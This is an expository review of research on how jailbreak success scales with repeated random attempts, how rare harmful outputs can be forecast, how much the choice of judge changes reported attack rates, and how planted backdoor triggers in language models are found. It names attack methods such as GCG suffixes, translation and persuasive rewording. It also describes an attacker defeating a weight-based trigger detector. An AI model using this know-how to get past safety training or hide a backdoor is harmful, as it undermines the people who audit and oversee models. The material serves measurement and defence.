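In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how the success rate of jailbreaks grows with the number of attempts. They took 159 harmful requests and kept changing each one at random, by scrambling letters, switching capitals and altering characters, until the model gave a harmful answer or they had tried 10,000 versions. The text stayed readable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain wording, 41% with up to 100 versions per request, and 78% with up to 10,000.

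For most models, the share of requests with at least one success in $N$ attempts roughly followed a power law:

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model. The curve through the two Claude figures has $a \approx 3.2$ and $b \approx 0.28$, so every tenfold increase in attempts cuts $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})$ nearly in half. It gives a success rate of 63% after 1,000 attempts and predicts 88% after 100,000.

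To test such forecasts, Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and compared its prediction with the final result. For text, the forecasts for 10,000 attempts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. For requests hidden in images and speech, the forecasts for 7,200 attempts were off by 6.3 and 2.5 points. The forecasts were accurate for models where the attacks' final success rate was low, but consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

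### Where the power law comes from

The power law is surprising because it implies slower progress than repeated attempts at a single request would. If a request gets through with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially with $k$. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows how the average over a set of such requests can still follow a power law.

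After $k$ attempts, nearly all requests with a success chance well above $1/k$ have succeeded, and nearly all with a chance well below $1/k$ have not. The share that has not yet succeeded therefore depends on how many requests have a chance below about $1/k$. Suppose 40% of requests have a chance below one in 100, 20% below one in 1,000 and 10% below one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts then halves that share, which is a power law with $b \approx 0.3$.

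The exact condition concerns the density $f(p)$ of success chances near zero. If

$$f(p) \approx C\,p^{\,b-1},$$

then for large $k$

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant once $b$ is fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a true power law requires this particular pile-up of very hard requests.

Tests of this account used the jailbreak data from Hughes and colleagues and results from small models solving maths problems. For each individual request, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but that is almost guaranteed when attempts are independent. The distribution of success chances across requests is better evidence, because it had roughly the shape the account requires wherever the average followed a power law. Llama 3 8B, whose success rate had risen faster than any power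 law, lacked the cluster of requests with success chances near zero. Every request to it had succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average's improvement.

This suggests that a better way to forecast is to estimate the distribution of success chances and calculate the average curve from it, rather than extend the curve directly. Requests that never succeed still help, because their number shows how much of the distribution lies below the smallest chance the test could measure. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method cut the relative error by about a factor of ten.

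Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made a practical method out of the same idea. They assume that the success chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate its parameter $\alpha$, which determines how common very hard requests are. From the success rate after $n$ attempts, they then predict the rate after $N$:

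$$\mathrm{ASR}(N) \approx 1 - \big(1-\mathrm{ASR}(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If 40% of requests get through within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 70%. In tests, forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 were off by an average of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. Which of two attacks works better can also depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the text did worse than another method on a single attempt but overtook it by the 15th.

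### From a small test to a whole deployment

These forecasts cover what happens when a fixed list of requests is tried more times. But a company about to release a model may have tested a thousand queries, while its users will send billions of different ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small sample of queries to try to predict the worst one in a large deployment.

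They start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces a refusal every time someone tests it may still have an elicitation probability of one in 3,000, and that number carries more information than the refusals do. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The theory of extreme values, which statisticians also use for floods, suggests that for large $n$

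$$-\log Q(n) \approx A\,n^{-d}.$$

Jones and colleagues estimate $A$ and $d$ from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the sample and extend the line.

Suppose the top 1% of queries have failure probabilities above $e^{-16}$, about one in nine million, and the top 0.1% have failure probabilities above $e^{-8}$, about one in 3,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, $n$, so the worst query in 10,000 should fail with a probability of about $e^{-4}$, or 2%, and the worst in 100,000 with a probability of about $e^{-2}$, or 14%. A test of 1,000 queries would probably produce no failures, but the probabilities measured in it are enough to predict the 14% failure rate.

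For the main test, a model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the models they were built on were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. The forecasts overall were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

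A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the 28% of forecasts outside it must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, because the average error across all forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but far smaller than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and looked for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

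The method assumes that the deployment's queries come from the same source as the sample. This matters a great deal for trigger strings, because a model writing readable questions would practically never produce an optimised suffix, and a forecast based on those questions therefore leaves such suffixes out. The forecast could be accurate for ordinary misuse but wrong once someone uses GCG to generate a suffix. Jones and colleagues also didn't study attackers who adapt to the model's replies, and none of their forecasts went further than three orders of magnitude.

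### Does the power law hold?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that an optimised suffix can change the form of the curve. Without one, the share of requests that survive $k$ attempts falls roughly as a power law. With a strong suffix, it falls as

$$1-\mathrm{ASR}(k) \approx C\,k^{-\nu}\,e^{-\mu k},$$

where the exponential factor eventually takes over.

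In Halder and colleagues' explanation, some plain requests almost never get through, and a few of these are enough to keep the average on a power law. A strong suffix gives even the safest request some minimum chance of getting through, and $\mu$ is approximately that minimum. If $\mu$ is 1%, the exponential factor is below one in 20,000 after 1,000 attempts. They saw the change in Llama 3.2 3B, but a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law under attack. They conclude that the outcome depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

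In September 2026, Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, challenged both the power law and the crossover with a model borrowed from the physics of glass. An attempt succeeds if it gets over a barrier. Part of the barrier, $\alpha$, belongs to the request, and part, $\eta$, depends on how the random change to the text turns out:

$$p = \min\!\big(1,\; e^{-\alpha-\eta/T}\big)$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. At $T = 1$, a request with $\alpha = 2$ gets through 0.7% of the time if $\eta$ is 3, and 8% of the time if another random change lowers $\eta$ to 0.5. Five numbers describe a whole model: the average and spread of $\alpha$ across requests, the average and spread of a parameter that sets how high the random barriers tend to be, and the correlation between $\alpha$ and that parameter.

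In this trap model, the logarithm of a request's average success chance roughly follows a normal distribution. Very hard requests are then too rare to produce a power law, and the curve keeps getting steeper. Biroli measured this steepening with the local exponent, the value of $b$ that best fits a short stretch of the curve. On 400 requests to Qwen 2.5 3B, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred, without levelling off. A rising exponent would also explain why the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were too low for the models that were easiest to break.

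The trap model forecast more accurately than the alternatives. It was fitted to 100 random changes per request, then used to predict how many requests would survive up to 10,000 changes. On two Qwen models, its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2, while the Beta method's were off by factors of about 1.7 and 2. But the fit used 300 replies to each changed request, or 30,000 replies per request, which is more than the 10,000 attempts being forecast. Most of the experiments also added random noise to the embeddings, which users can't do, although a check that changed characters instead gave similar results.

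Biroli explains the crossover to exponential decay as a side effect of small test sets. An average over 400 requests is a sum of 400 exponentials. Once all but the hardest request have almost certainly got through, the curve follows that one request, whose survival probability falls exponentially. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the requests, the exponential part began later for larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

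The three accounts differ in what should happen as tests get larger:

| Account | Local exponent as attempts increase | Effect of testing more requests |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | Settles at a fixed value | Stays at that value for longer |
| Exponential crossover | Eventually grows in proportion to the number of attempts | Steepening begins at the same point |
| Trap model | Grows by a similar amount with each tenfold increase | Any sudden steepening begins later |

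Existing data don't distinguish between them, partly because the two 2026 studies used different attacks. Halder and colleagues found the crossover with optimised suffixes, while Biroli tested random changes and states that the trap model doesn't cover searches such as GCG. A strong suffix would also get the hardest request through sooner, which would make the side effect appear sooner.

A better test would attach one optimised suffix to several thousand requests and sample replies to each until the suffix had worked several times on even the hardest request. Any request with a success chance of one in 100,000 would need hundreds of thousands of replies. Researchers could then draw subsets of different sizes and see whether the steep part of the curve stays in place or moves. They could also look at the distribution of success chances. If the lowest chance did not approach zero as they added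 requests, that would support Halder and colleagues.

### What the judge counts as a success

Such a test would also need a very accurate judge. Suppose a model refuses a request every time, but the judge wrongly marks one refusal in 10,000 as a harmful answer. After 10,000 attempts, there is a 63% chance that the request will appear to have succeeded at least once, the same as if the model really gave a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts.

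Such errors can change the curve's shape as well as its height. A judge with a constant error rate gives every request a minimum apparent chance of success, and under that condition the formula from Halder and colleagues becomes exponential. Their experiments on Llama and OLMo models used Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, as the judge. Some of the crossover could therefore come from the judge, and checking the flagged answers for the hardest requests by hand would show how much.

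In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, with 50 harmful requests for each model, and scored the results in three ways. The first, keyword matching, counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third is a larger Qwen model instructed to check whether the reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is. The table gives success rates over all 150 combinations of request and model.

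| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| GCG suffix | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Plain request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the least successful under the Qwen judge. Of the 50 final Vicuna replies that the researchers read, 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such replies as successes because they contain no refusal, even though they don't help anyone do harm.

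The Qwen judge wasn't always the strictest, since the classifier rejected every science-fiction answer while the Qwen judge accepted more than a third. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for the replies as a whole, so they can't tell which judge was most accurate. A forecaster using the GCG results could start from 66% or 21%, depending on the judge, and no extrapolation formula can correct the difference.

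The problem remains with more attempts. The researchers also sent each plain request to Llama 2 a hundred times at an ordinary temperature. Every request succeeded at least once according to keyword matching, but only half did according to the Qwen judge. Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

Biroli ran into the same difficulty. On the same set of replies, one automatic judge flagged 4.4% as unsafe and another flagged 0.3%. When people checked samples of the flagged replies without knowing which judge had flagged them, they agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. The hardest request should dominate the curve after about 100 attempts using the first judge's flags, and after about 20,000 using the second's. The trap model extrapolated well with both judges, so the form of a forecast may be right even when a bad judge makes its numbers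 wrong.

Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged answer by hand, which kept wrongly flagged answers from inflating their success rates. But their program stopped working on a request at the first flagged answer, so if a person later rejected that answer, the request counted as a failure without having had its full number of attempts. This flattened the curves for some models.

### Finding a trigger that someone has planted

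Even a perfect forecast of the success rate wouldn't show which strings work. A randomly altered prompt that succeeds once may not be a reliable trigger. When Hughes and colleagues reused successful prompts, the prompts worked again only about 20% of the time. For triggers that nobody planted, the ranking of under-trained tokens is still the closest thing to a list made in advance, because measures such as dominance can only be applied once there is a suffix to measure.

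Planted triggers allow a cleaner test because the researchers know the right answer. For *ToxScreen* (2026), Anthony Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained about 800 models with hidden triggers, starting from six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some triggers stop the model from refusing. Others make it label harmful text as safe, or write negatively, either in general or about one person. Whoever searches for the trigger has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a copy of the model without the trigger.

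The simplest method was to try tokens one at a time. The researchers tested the planted trigger and about 24,000 random tokens by adding each one to some 150 test prompts, then ranked them by success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Testers can therefore often pick out the trigger from a list of candidates, but the researchers had put it on the list, so the result doesn't show that anyone would have found it otherwise. Trying every token in the vocabulary would find a single-token trigger, but not a longer phrase.

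Many tokens other than the planted trigger often caused the failure too. In the Llama 3.1 8B model trained to drop its refusals, the median random token had a success rate of 53%. In a Qwen3 4B model trained for the same purpose, the planted trigger ranked only 345th. The poisoning had made these models easy to break in general, which hides the trigger but gives an auditor a useful warning sign.

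GCG never recovered a planted trigger. It found generic jailbreak suffixes instead, as would be expected if many strings can stop a refusal and the search rewards them all equally. Adding a reward for moving the model away from its refusal direction produced stronger jailbreaks but still didn't recover any triggers.

Anthony Hughes and colleagues therefore looked for something that distinguishes a planted trigger from an ordinary jailbreak. They take the refusal component $B$ of the residual stream and measure how strongly the input affects the weights' influence on it:

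$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights of the last few layers and $x$ the input. The number $\sigma_1$ is the largest factor by which $M$ can stretch a small change to the input, and $\rho(c)$ is $\sigma_1$ with candidate $c$ attached divided by $\sigma_1$ without it. If attaching $c$ lowers $\sigma_1$ from 10 to 3, $\rho(c)$ is 0.3. A low value suggests that the candidate has largely disconnected the refusal from the weights that normally control it.

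Most planted triggers combined a high success rate with a $\rho$ of 0.80 or less, while most ordinary jailbreak tokens had a higher $\rho$. But the paper's description of the method gives a threshold of 0.70, so the researchers may have chosen 0.80 after seeing the results. In a LessWrong post from July 2026 that accompanies the paper, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a scan of the vocabulary using this measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Neither version of GCG ever recovered it.

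The post also argues that anyone searching for a hidden trigger has to know which behaviour to look for, because many ordinary phrases, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, change a normal model's behaviour just as sharply.

Sometimes a model reacts to many related strings, so there isn't one exact trigger to find. Anthony Hughes and colleagues trained some models to react to various ways of referring to Joe Biden. In Llama 3.1 8B, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the behavior, with success rates of up to 97%. The model had learned to react to prominent American politicians, so an auditor who reported "Obama" as a trigger would be describing the model correctly, even though that name wasn't a trigger in the training data.

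### Reading the trigger from the weights

It is also possible to name a trigger token without running the suspect model at all. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the suspect one and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. The raw scores are nearly useless, because any further training tends to affect the same tokens. Two harmless training runs gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. So Khilar compares each token's score $s_t$ with the scores from a handful of harmless runs, which have mean $m_t$ and standard deviation $d_t$:

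$$z_t = \frac{s_t - m_t}{d_t}$$

If a token scores 9 in the suspect model and averages 5 in the harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then $z_t$ is 8. A token that scores 20 in every model gets a $z_t$ near zero.

The token with the highest $z_t$, excluding punctuation and short fragments, belonged to the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary cases on two small models, one of which has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before creating these triggers, so this is a real prediction. However, the procedure identifies only one token of the phrase, and the auditor needs the original model for comparison. That comparison isn't possible for a jailbreak string that nobody planted, because there are no separate models from before and after planting.

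An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar added the score to the training objective as a penalty, the method failed every time. The trigger still worked perfectly, and the model did just as well on normal questions. The score also doesn't locate the cause, since the trigger still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the weights used to compute it to their original values. In theory, an attacker with enough skill in cryptography could hide a trigger from every efficient test.

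*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for planted triggers. Models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a trigger, so the scanner gets the suspect model to leak pieces of its training text and looks for those that produce the unusual attention patterns and outputs typical of a trigger. It needs neither the original model nor a guess about the hidden behaviour. According to Khilar, it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models with no false alarms.

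The leak can be very small, though. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a model that reacts to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the trigger, and that one wouldn't have caused the reaction. Triggers that depend on meaning have also been difficult for other methods. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports recovering them in toy models but not in more realistic ones.

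A public contest gives some idea of how hard it is to find triggers in large models. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street offered access to three large language models with hidden triggers, plus a smaller one for practice. A participant's account, *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, identifies the large ones as versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The participant made no progress by prompting the models and studying their activations, but succeeded with some of them using other methods that relied on the weights.

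According to Jane Street's update, as reported in tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people had found the practice trigger by the end, and three had fully worked out one of the large models. Nobody fully identified the triggers in the other two. The practice trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often reacted to any mention of pi, so even the people who planted the trigger hadn't predicted everything that would set the model off.
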